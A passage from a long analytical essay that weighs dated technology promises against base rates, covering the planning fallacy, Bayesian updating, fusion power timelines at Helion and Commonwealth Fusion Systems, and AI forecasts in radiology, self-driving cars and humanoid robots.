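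- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment
- 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result
- 5 had led to a product licensed for clinical use
- 1 had led to a product in extensive use

The success rate after about 20 years was therefore 5% for licensing and 1% for wide use, and the rate after five years cannot have been higher. Success rates may be higher in other fields, because laboratory findings are further from the market than working prototypes and medicine has unusually demanding tests. But most of these promises failed even though they came from experts writing about their own work in journals that reject most submissions.

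Findings with an industry author reached trials about eight times as fast as those without one. Companies may have sped up the work or picked the findings most likely to succeed. In either case, a company's decision to spend its own money on a discovery was a better sign of its prospects than the scientists' enthusiasm.

### The planning fallacy

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert was then asked how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought that this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

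Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for this tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of one's own plans. The team had taken an "inside view", in which people imagine the steps of their own project and add up the time. In an "outside view", a forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how they turned out, and judges where the new one belongs among them. The expert already had the information for an outside view, but he didn't use it until somebody asked.

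Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting the data this method requires, and his database covers more than 16,000 projects. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that a little under half finished on budget, but only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% met both targets and delivered the promised benefits, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023).

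The results differ enormously by type of project. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare costs, after inflation, with the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest:

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
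| Fossil-fuelled power | 18% | 15% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

They attribute solar power's record to its repeated use of one standard part, the solar cell, which fits Wilson and colleagues' argument for small units. Software is not always predictable. Most information technology projects avoided large overruns, but a minority had overruns so large that they raised the average to 73%.

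Nuclear projects also take 65% longer than planned, according to a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. At that rate, a plant scheduled to take five years would take more than eight. A promise made before anyone has agreed to pay for a plant is even less reliable, because Flyvbjerg's team starts counting only at the final decision to invest. This also helps explain why transmission lines do so well in the table, since the years of argument over permits mostly come before that decision.

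Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view is harder to apply to a new and unfamiliar technology, because it is harder to choose a comparison class, and that the method can miss unprecedented results. For example, there are no past fusion power plants to compare a new one with. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) therefore recommends using data from other large projects, while acknowledging that the risks may differ.

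A forecast that advanced AI will transform engineering is easier to defend if it names the step that AI will shorten and shows that AI has already shortened that step on a similar project. Saying that no past project is comparable is a weaker defence. That may turn out to be true, but Kahneman's team also had reasons to think about its own project and ignore the others.

### Who gains from a promise

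Forecasts can be inaccurate because of honest optimism, but also because of what Flyvbjerg calls "strategic misrepresentation", in which people deliberately understate costs and exaggerate benefits to get their project funded. He thinks misrepresentation explains more of the inaccuracy when competition for funds is intense, and optimism explains more when there is little competition.

Founders of technology companies need investors long before they have a product, and an investor who backs many companies can profit even if most fail. A founder with a 10% chance of meeting an ambitious date may therefore do better by announcing it than by giving a realistic one. Officials use promises to defend budgets and attract industry, and they have often left office by the promised date. Researchers compete for grants and space in journals, where a possible cure attracts more attention than a result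 about one protein.

Critics have incentives too. Sceptics gain a reputation for good sense by predicting that a technology will be late, and they are usually right because most technologies are late. Few people check the exceptions. Sceptics can also protect themselves by redefining success after each advance, as promoters do after each delay. A critic's confidence is no better evidence than a founder's unless the critic has named a specific event and date.

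A promise is more informative if its maker would lose something by being wrong. A contract can require a supplier to pay for late delivery. Public milestones reveal delays early, especially if money depends on them. When NASA paid companies to develop cargo spacecraft in the 2000s, it released the money in stages. It ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler in 2007 because the company had not raised enough private funding.

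Bets also penalize forecasters for being wrong. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over ten years, after inflation. Simon won, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. But a bet of that size would not deter a founder from making a prediction that could raise a billion dollars. A contractual penalty is also a weak deterrent if the company would go bankrupt before it had to pay.

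### Forecasts that were too slow

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting too little. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016, having grown by about 40% a year rather than the roughly 12% the scenario implied. The scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so the IEA did not present it as a prediction, but many readers used it as one. Later editions kept underestimating solar power for years.

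Governments can also be too cautious. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that China met several of its climate goals early because solar and wind power grew at record rates.

AI has surprised forecasters even more. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave it an average chance of 2.3% by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both groups had also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, which makes it less likely that they were simply unlucky on this question.

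Even forecasters who expect rapid progress have sometimes underestimated it. The AI Futures Project expected too much of AI in 2025 and too little in 2026. Errors in both directions are a good reason to give wide ranges of dates.

The economist John Kay argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. He also mentions automated grocery stores, which companies could build but customers didn't want.

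Solar panels were already on sale when the IEA underestimated them, and the AI progress that surprised forecasters was in software that companies could test and improve within months. Neither case shows that a machine that nobody has got working yet will arrive ahead of schedule. They are better evidence that forecasts don't all err in the same direction. If forecasters keep underestimating AI, they may also underestimate how much it can help design such a machine.

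### Combining a claim with a base rate

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, shows how much a five-year claim should change someone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 comparable technologies, 50 (5%) will be in use within five years. If people make confident five-year claims about 60% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950, 30 claims will be true and 190 will be false. A claim therefore raises the chance that a technology will be in use within five years from 5% to about 14% (30 in 220).

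The same calculation is shorter with odds, which divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely people are to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Here the ratio is 3, which raises the odds from 5/95 to 15/95, again a probability of about 14%. The ratio would have to be 19 to raise the probability to 50%. If people make the claim just as readily when it is false, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%.

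A promise is therefore stronger evidence when the person making it faces a penalty if it fails. If a penalty deterred three quarters of the people who would have made false claims and nobody who would have made true ones, about 48 false claims would remain alongside the 30 true ones, and the probability that a claim is true would rise to 39%. Repetition adds much less, because ten officials who repeat one company's forecast provide little more evidence than the company does alone.

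The comparison class matters at least as much as the claim. With a likelihood ratio of three throughout, rates from several sources give very different answers:

| Comparison class | Base rate | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Energy technologies climbing three steps in maturity in five years (estimate from IEA data) | 0.9% | 3% |
| Promising medical findings licensed within about 20 years | 5% | 14% |
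| Successful technologies that went from prototype to market within five years (Gross and colleagues) | 15% | 35% |
| Energy technologies climbing at least one step in five years (IEA) | 40% | 67% |

The choice of row should depend on the technology's stage, because a promoter can choose the last row and a critic the first without either making an arithmetic error. A developer with a full-size demonstration plant may have only one step left before reaching the market, while one with a small prototype has several.

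Some rates already include the effect of someone making a claim, so multiplying them by three would count that effect twice. Fye and colleagues' 38% is the success rate of forecasts people made, so it is comparable with the right-hand column. Flyvbjerg's 8.5% is too, because every project in his database began with a promised budget and schedule.

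## Promised dates for fusion power

Few technologies have as long a record of dated promises as fusion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Wright made a similar claim, that we will know how to harness it within five years.

Fusion merges light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most developers plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They must heat this fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and keep the plasma hot and dense long enough for the nuclei to react.

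An announcement of "energy gain" may mean only gain in the fuel, where fusion releases more energy than the machine delivers to the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laser laboratory, achieved this in December 2022, when about 2 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

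Net electricity means that a whole plant generates more electricity than it consumes. A steam turbine could have turned NIF's 3.15 megajoules of heat into perhaps 1.3 megajoules of electricity, or 0.3% of what the lasers used.

To be profitable, a fusion plant must also run reliably for decades and sell its electricity at a price customers accept. A plant that ran for eight months of each year and spent the other four under repair would have to charge 50% more than one that ran all year to recover the same construction cost.

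### How the expected date has moved

In February 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, which implied grid power by 2003 at the latest. Temming reprints the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. Like Wright, Rose gave one date for being ready and another for supplying electricity, but he left at least 20 years between them, compared with Wright's three to ten.

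Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, a review in the *Journal of Fusion Energy*, collected such forecasts from 45 publications dating from the mid-1980s to 2022. They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away", read the results and recorded each number, taking the middle of any range. They separated forecasts of the first electricity from those of the first commercial plant, and fitted curves to both. The curve for first electricity gives these waits, from which the implied dates follow:

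| Year of forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The expected date for fusion power slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2012, then didn't move over the next ten years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

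The evidence for that is thin. Only one of the forecasts of first electricity that Takeda and colleagues collected is from before 2000, so their figure for 1992 depends mostly on a single remark. About a dozen of the entries repeat some version of the joke that fusion is always decades away. One is a book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, yet they count it as a forecast of 50 years. They argue that the number a writer chooses to repeat reflects what the writer believes, but that is hard to accept when the writer is disputing the number.

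The review also measures confidence, which can rise because start-ups are advertising early dates. Checking forecasts that have come due is a better test. A 1989 report put fusion 10 or 20 years away, and a 2016 article put commercial fusion electricity "probably still 10 years away", but both were wrong. Another 1989 report, by a committee led by the physicist John Holdren, expected large-scale commercial use no earlier than 2015 and probably after 2030. That forecast could still be right, but it is hard to prove wrong because it gave no latest date.

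### Whether money explains the delay

Fusion researchers often reply that the early dates assumed budgets they never received. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, writes that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. Funding surged after the oil crisis of the 1970s but collapsed when oil became cheap again, and the American programme then stagnated for 20 years. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and so has an interest in this explanation, but official documents support it.

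In 1976 the US government's energy research agency published a plan with five levels of spending. With the most money, a demonstration power plant would run by 1990. With a moderate budget it would run by 2005, and with the smallest budget perhaps never. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century but didn't provide the money. People who mock the dates from this period usually leave out the budgets they depended on.

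The defence works less well for machines that governments did pay for. Congress funded a large experimental reactor at Princeton that was meant to release as much fusion energy as went into heating the plasma. It ran from 1982 to 1997 and never reached that goal. The government also paid for NIF, which was supposed to achieve gain in the fuel by 2012 but took ten more years. Temming noted in 2018 that ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2025. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039.

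Lack of money therefore explains much of why nobody has built a fusion power station, but researchers also underestimated how hard the physics and engineering would be. Lack of money would be a weaker excuse for missing today's promised dates. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot.

### Helion's promise to Microsoft

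Helion, a company near Seattle, has made the most ambitious promises. In 2014 it received part of a $1.5 million investment from the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Y Combinator's blog reported that Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, thought the company could take three years to build a reactor that broke even on energy. Helion did not meet that date, but $1.5 million would not have been enough to build the reactor.

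In 2021 Helion raised $500 million and planned to demonstrate net electricity in 2024 with Polaris, its seventh prototype. It missed that date too. In July 2025 a spokesperson said Polaris was on track to generate electricity later that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant, slated to be online* (2025). Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reported that by June 2026 Helion had published no results confirming net electricity, although Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium.

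In May 2023 Helion promised fusion power within five years. It announced a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would be online by 2028 and would generate at least 50 megawatts after a year of increasing output (Helion, 2023). The contract includes financial penalties for failing to deliver. Helion began work on the site of the plant, called Orion, in July 2025 and said it was still on track.

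Permits have not been the main obstacle. American regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like conventional nuclear reactors, which makes licensing simpler. Washington State's health department licensed Helion to operate Orion in June 2026, before the company's prototype had shown that a fusion power plant could work. One licence covers radioactive materials and the other covers radioactive emissions to the air. World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports that Helion had finished Orion's assembly building and started earthwork for the generator building, but was still negotiating its grid connection.

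Helion then began to hedge on its 2028 date. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. In *The world's first fusion power plant*, Helion now promises only "initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts that year.

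Helion also lowered the goal for Polaris from net electricity to "electricity from fusion". Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* explains that the word "net" wasn't as clear as the company had intended. The new wording is less clear, because a machine could meet the goal by producing a little electricity from fusion while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

The newest date is from November 2026, when Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next* (2026) reported that Helion was aiming for full power by the end of 2030. The 2023 announcement implied the end of 2029, so the official delay is only about a year. The change in wording matters more, because it may let Helion avoid a penalty without delivering electricity. According to Siebens, the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations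 by the end of 2028", and Neuhauser found it unclear whether that includes supplying electricity.

### Why physicists doubt Helion's design

Most designs use the heat of fusion to make steam. Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them with magnets. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current directly in the surrounding coils. The company says it can recover more than 95% of the electricity this way.

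The recovery rate matters because it determines how much fusion the machine needs. Suppose each pulse uses 100 units of electricity, fusion adds F units and the coils recover a share r of the total. The machine breaks even when

r(100 + F) = 100

With 95% recovery, fusion has to add about 5 units. With 85%, Helion's modeled estimate for the plasma's energy, it has to add about 18. A steam plant that converted 40% of its heat to electricity would need fusion to add 150. Real machines would need more in each case because of other losses and the electricity their equipment uses.

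Several physicists doubt that Helion's plasma can do even this much. John Slough, a co-founder who has split with the company, thinks colliding plasmas at such speed makes them unstable, so they lose their magnetic confinement too soon. Kirtley replies that Slough uses dated models and that the pulses end before many instabilities can grow.

The physicist Karl Lackner disputes Helion's assumption that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons. Another physicist, Timothée Nicolas, calculates that a reactor like Helion's Polaris probably couldn't make up for its energy losses. Helion responds that it can recover energy before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

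Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Helion publishes very little data. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that direct recovery would be a real advantage if it worked, but that the company's progress was hard to assess. Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026, but they can profit from backing long shots, so the valuation is weak evidence that the plant will be on time.

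Helion's fuel is another difficulty. The company eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, which would release fewer energetic neutrons but needs about 200 million degrees. Helium-3 is also extremely scarce, so Helion plans to make its own. Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion energy program* reports that Slough also objected to this choice of fuel, because he says deuterium and tritium give 250 times the energy gain.

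### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Helion's best-funded American rival, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. It is building a tokamak, a machine that holds plasma in a ring with magnets. Researchers have run tokamaks since the 1950s, and CFS's main innovation is a stronger magnet, which lets the machine be smaller. CFS and its academic partners published the physics case for their test reactor, SPARC, in 2020, so outsiders can check it.

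| | Helion | CFS |
|---|---|---|
| Test machine | Polaris | SPARC |
| Its goal | Electricity from fusion, originally net electricity | Gain in the fuel |
| First target | 2024 | 2025 |
| Status in 2026 | Running, no net electricity shown | Under construction, start planned for 2027 |
| Power plant | Orion, 50 megawatts | ARC, 400 megawatts |
| First target for the plant | 2028 | About 2033 |
| Latest target for the plant | Full power by the end of 2030 | Early 2030s |
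| Customer | Microsoft | Google, for half the output |

CFS installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets in January 2026. Its original schedule left about eight years between SPARC and a power plant. SPARC has since slipped by two years, but the date for ARC, the power plant planned for Virginia, has barely changed, so CFS now has about two fewer years to learn from SPARC's results.

SPARC is more likely than Polaris to do what its builders promise, because its physics is better established and its goal is easier. But SPARC won't generate electricity. ARC would have to extract heat, make its own tritium and run for long periods, and no machine has yet done all three. If SPARC succeeds, that will be good evidence about the plasma but much weaker evidence that ARC will open on time.

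### What AI does in fusion

AI has helped most with controlling plasma, which changes too fast for a person to steer. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI system in a simulator, rewarding it for holding the plasma in a chosen shape. It then controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne.

A related task is preventing disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes its magnetic field and can damage the machine. In 2024 a Princeton team reported that AI could predict one common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead at a tokamak in San Diego and adjust the plasma to avoid it. In 2025 an MIT-led team combined a neural network with physics equations to plan safe shutdowns of the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne, then tested the plans on the machine.

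These systems learn from records of earlier runs, which a new reactor doesn't have. Operators can't let a commercial reactor fail repeatedly to collect examples. Models that include known physics need less data, but somebody still has to show that they work on a larger machine with a hotter plasma.

AI also speeds up design and simulation. In 2025 researchers from CFS and two national laboratories described a program that calculates which parts of SPARC's inner wall are shielded from the plasma's heat. It takes milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for the older software, so engineers can try many more designs. The same year, NIF's scientists reported that before their successful 2022 shot, they had used a model combining simulations, past experiments and machine learning to estimate a 74% chance of achieving gain.

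CFS is working with Google DeepMind on running SPARC, and in January 2026 it announced a digital copy of the reactor with Nvidia and Siemens. These tools could save months of experiments once SPARC is running, but they can't do much to shorten the years of construction, which started in 2021.

The remaining problems are mostly physical. Fusion neutrons weaken a reactor's walls and make them radioactive. AI can suggest stronger materials, but no existing facility can expose samples to as many neutrons of the right energy as a power plant would. A facility in Spain intended for this purpose should open in the 2030s.

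Tritium is also scarce, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. A reactor producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous running, more than the world's civilian supply. The reactor would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which absorbs neutrons and releases tritium. So far researchers have done this only in the laboratory.

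Reliability may be harder still. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental reactors to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that one failure inside the plasma chamber could take months to repair. AI could detect some faults early and help design parts that robots can replace quickly, but engineers will still need years of operation to find out which parts fail.

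### The two parts of Wright's claim

Wright's first claim is more likely than not to come true by September 2030 if knowing how to harness fusion only means having a machine that holds plasma with magnets, achieves gain in the fuel and gives engineers a credible design for a power plant. SPARC could start two years late and still have a year to produce the result. AI helps because much of the remaining work is control and simulation.

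Knowing how to build a plant that works is much harder. It would require net electricity, a working supply of tritium and walls that last. The chance of having all of these by 2030 is probably below one in ten, because the machines that could test them together don't exist yet. Better designs would come too late unless AI also sped up the construction of those machines.

Wright's range for grid power, 2033 to 2040, is easier to defend if a pilot plant counts. Carter thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible, and Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that one could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. Their views fit the forecasts Takeda and colleagues collected, which imply a date of 2040. A first connection by 2040 is therefore reasonably likely. A connection by 2033 would require Helion or CFS to come close to meeting its schedule, and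 both have missed dates for their test machines.

Commercial power is likely to take longer. Cowley expects pilot plants to need about ten years of testing, which would put a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Other technologies took a median of 18 years to go from prototype to first commercial use, according to Gross and colleagues. If SPARC works in 2027 and counts as the first working prototype, the same interval would put commercial fusion in 2045. Wright's latest date would require commercial use within 13 years of the prototype, and his earliest within six.

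## Promised dates for AI in radiology, self-driving cars, humanoid robots and drug discovery

Promises about AI in radiology, driving, robotics and drug discovery are easier to judge than fusion forecasts, which have to allow for problems nobody has met yet because nobody has built a working fusion power plant. In each of the four AI fields, the technology had already done something impressive when somebody promised a date, and several of those dates have passed.

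### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years (by November 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (until November 2026).

For some narrow tasks, Hinton was roughly right about the software. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, with a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk and most needed only one reader. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. The AI replaced the second radiologist for most scans, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

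Software that works in one hospital may not work in another. In 2018 American researchers tested programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they did significantly worse on images from other hospitals in three of five comparisons. The programs could identify which hospital an image came from, which had improved their predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. By mid-2025 American regulators had authorised about 950 AI products for radiology, but most products look for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong.

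Hospitals have been slow to use these products. In a European survey, 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024, up from 20% in 2018. England's health service paid for AI to help read chest scans at 66 hospital groups, which were supposed to sign contracts by the end of 2023. Researchers at University College London found that 23 of the 66 were still not using it in June 2025. The hospitals had old computer systems and busy staff, and contracting alone took four to ten months longer than planned.

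Meanwhile the number of radiologists has grown. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. One growing hospital group doesn't represent the whole labour market, but American programmes also offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and Britain's Royal College of Radiologists reported a shortage of almost 30%.

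Better software didn't reduce the number of radiology jobs, partly because reading images is only part of the work. A study at three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, carrying out procedures and advising other doctors. If AI halved the reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day, and 22% more patients would fill the day again. Demand for scans has been rising anyway, and faster results give doctors a reason to order more.

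Hinton has since withdrawn his advice to stop training radiologists. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't justify the advice, because American radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If programmes had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended around 2021, with no software ready to replace them.

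Most of this evidence predates the AI systems of 2026. A system that could read any scan and write the whole report would take over much more of the job than software that looks for one condition. But it would still have to get through the contracts and old computer systems that delayed the simpler products.

### Self-driving cars

Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared* describes a period when people in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street talked as if fully self-driving cars were at most five years away. Companies gave dates to match:

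| Who and when | Promise | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Selected families in Phoenix rode with a safety driver |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | None on sale |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Drivers still had to supervise |
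| Ford, 2016 | "High-volume" driverless cars in a taxi service in 2021 | No such service; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Postponed, then abandoned in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | Fewer than 1,000 cars in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |

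Brin's five-year prediction came closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after he made the prediction.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and well-known sceptic, chose the predictions himself. They also depended on the same technology, so the 18 misses are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones.

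Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one eight years early. He doesn't fully count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. That distinction is reasonable for an engineer, but a passenger would probably consider the service driverless.

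#### How large the service is now

Waymo's service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Brooks had expected ten by the end of the year. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate of about 1,840 cars for the whole fleet, so it has roughly doubled in a year.

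The best figures on rides come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That is about 170 a week for each car in the two big Californian fleets. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo would give roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide. China also has large services, such as Baidu's, which the company said gave 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

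Waymo's growth has been uneven. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026, and rides fell over the summer. Weekly rides in September were only 8% higher than in April. Miles driven in California almost doubled in a year, but nearly half of the third-quarter miles were driven without a passenger, perhaps because Waymo added cars faster than it gained customers.

At the third quarter's pace, Waymo would cover about 133 million miles a year in California, or roughly 0.04% of the miles people drive there. If its mileage doubled every year, it would reach 10% of that total in eight years. If it grew by 50% a year, as rides did, it would take almost 14 years.

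It is also unclear whether Waymo's service pays for itself. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss may be smaller.

#### Why it took so long

Cars could drive themselves in good conditions long before anyone could remove the human driver. Brooks recalls, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a talk in 1987 about a car that steered itself along a freeway near Munich. Waymo's public service began 33 years after that demonstration.

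Much of the remaining work was on rare events. Something that happens once in a million miles, such as a box falling off the lorry in front, would happen to a typical American driver about once in 75 years. A prototype can go months without meeting such an event, but a taxi service has to handle them regularly. Waymo's Californian cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have met this one about 33 times, or two or three times a week.

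A precaution that causes no trouble with a few self-driving cars can cause problems with many. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm this. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

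Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a fatal crash would be

e^(−1.09n / 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% when n is about 275 million, so a company would have to drive that many miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than people. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo could now cover the distance in about two years in California alone, but it needed permission to run a large fleet before it could collect evidence that quickly.

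Companies got around this by counting less serious crashes, which are more common. A study by Waymo staff and others covered the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated that serious injuries were about 85% less frequent than with human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but regulators also collect crash reports. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars in California had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. That figure includes even the lightest contact.

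One bad crash can undo years of progress on self-driving cars. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise was not open with regulators about the incident, and California suspended its permit. General Motors closed the service the following year.

Waymo expanded more slowly, one city at a time. It has to test in each place, get permission where the state requires it, and set up depots for charging and cleaning. In San Diego and Tampa, it first admitted people gradually from a waiting list. Six weeks later, in October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone there could book a ride. Expansion is getting quicker. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the new areas were all due to open within a week.

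The cars also need less help than sceptics assumed. The regulator's data show one remote assistance stop about every 200 miles, though the count may leave out questions that staff answer while a car keeps moving. Brooks wrote in January that the cars were believed to need help from remote staff every few miles.

Tesla instead wanted one system that would work everywhere, with cheaper sensors, in cars that customers already owned. It had achieved much less by the end of 2025. Its taxi service in Austin had started that summer with about 30 cars and an employee in each one. Musk said in October that the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but a month later he promised only to double it.

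### Humanoid robots

Promises made in 2026 about humanoid robots are at least as bold as those made about self-driving cars ten years earlier. In August, the chief executive of the German company Neura Robotics said that robots would take over every physical task "in the next 2-5 years", with "no exceptions", according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. Taken literally, his claim means that all physical work will be automated by August 2031.

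Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of the Chinese company AgiBot, made a narrower claim in September. Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*, reports that he expects robots to reach the level of the first ChatGPT within three to five years, meaning they would do common tasks, not just specialised ones, with a success rate of 80 to 90%. The promise is only about what robots will be able to do, so it could be met even if nobody bought them.

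MIT Technology Review collected bold claims about humanoid robots in its October article *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, claimed in January that humanoid robots would match human ability in 2026. Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus robot could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027, perhaps for as little as $20,000. According to TechSpot, he has also said that Tesla could be making a million a year by 2030.

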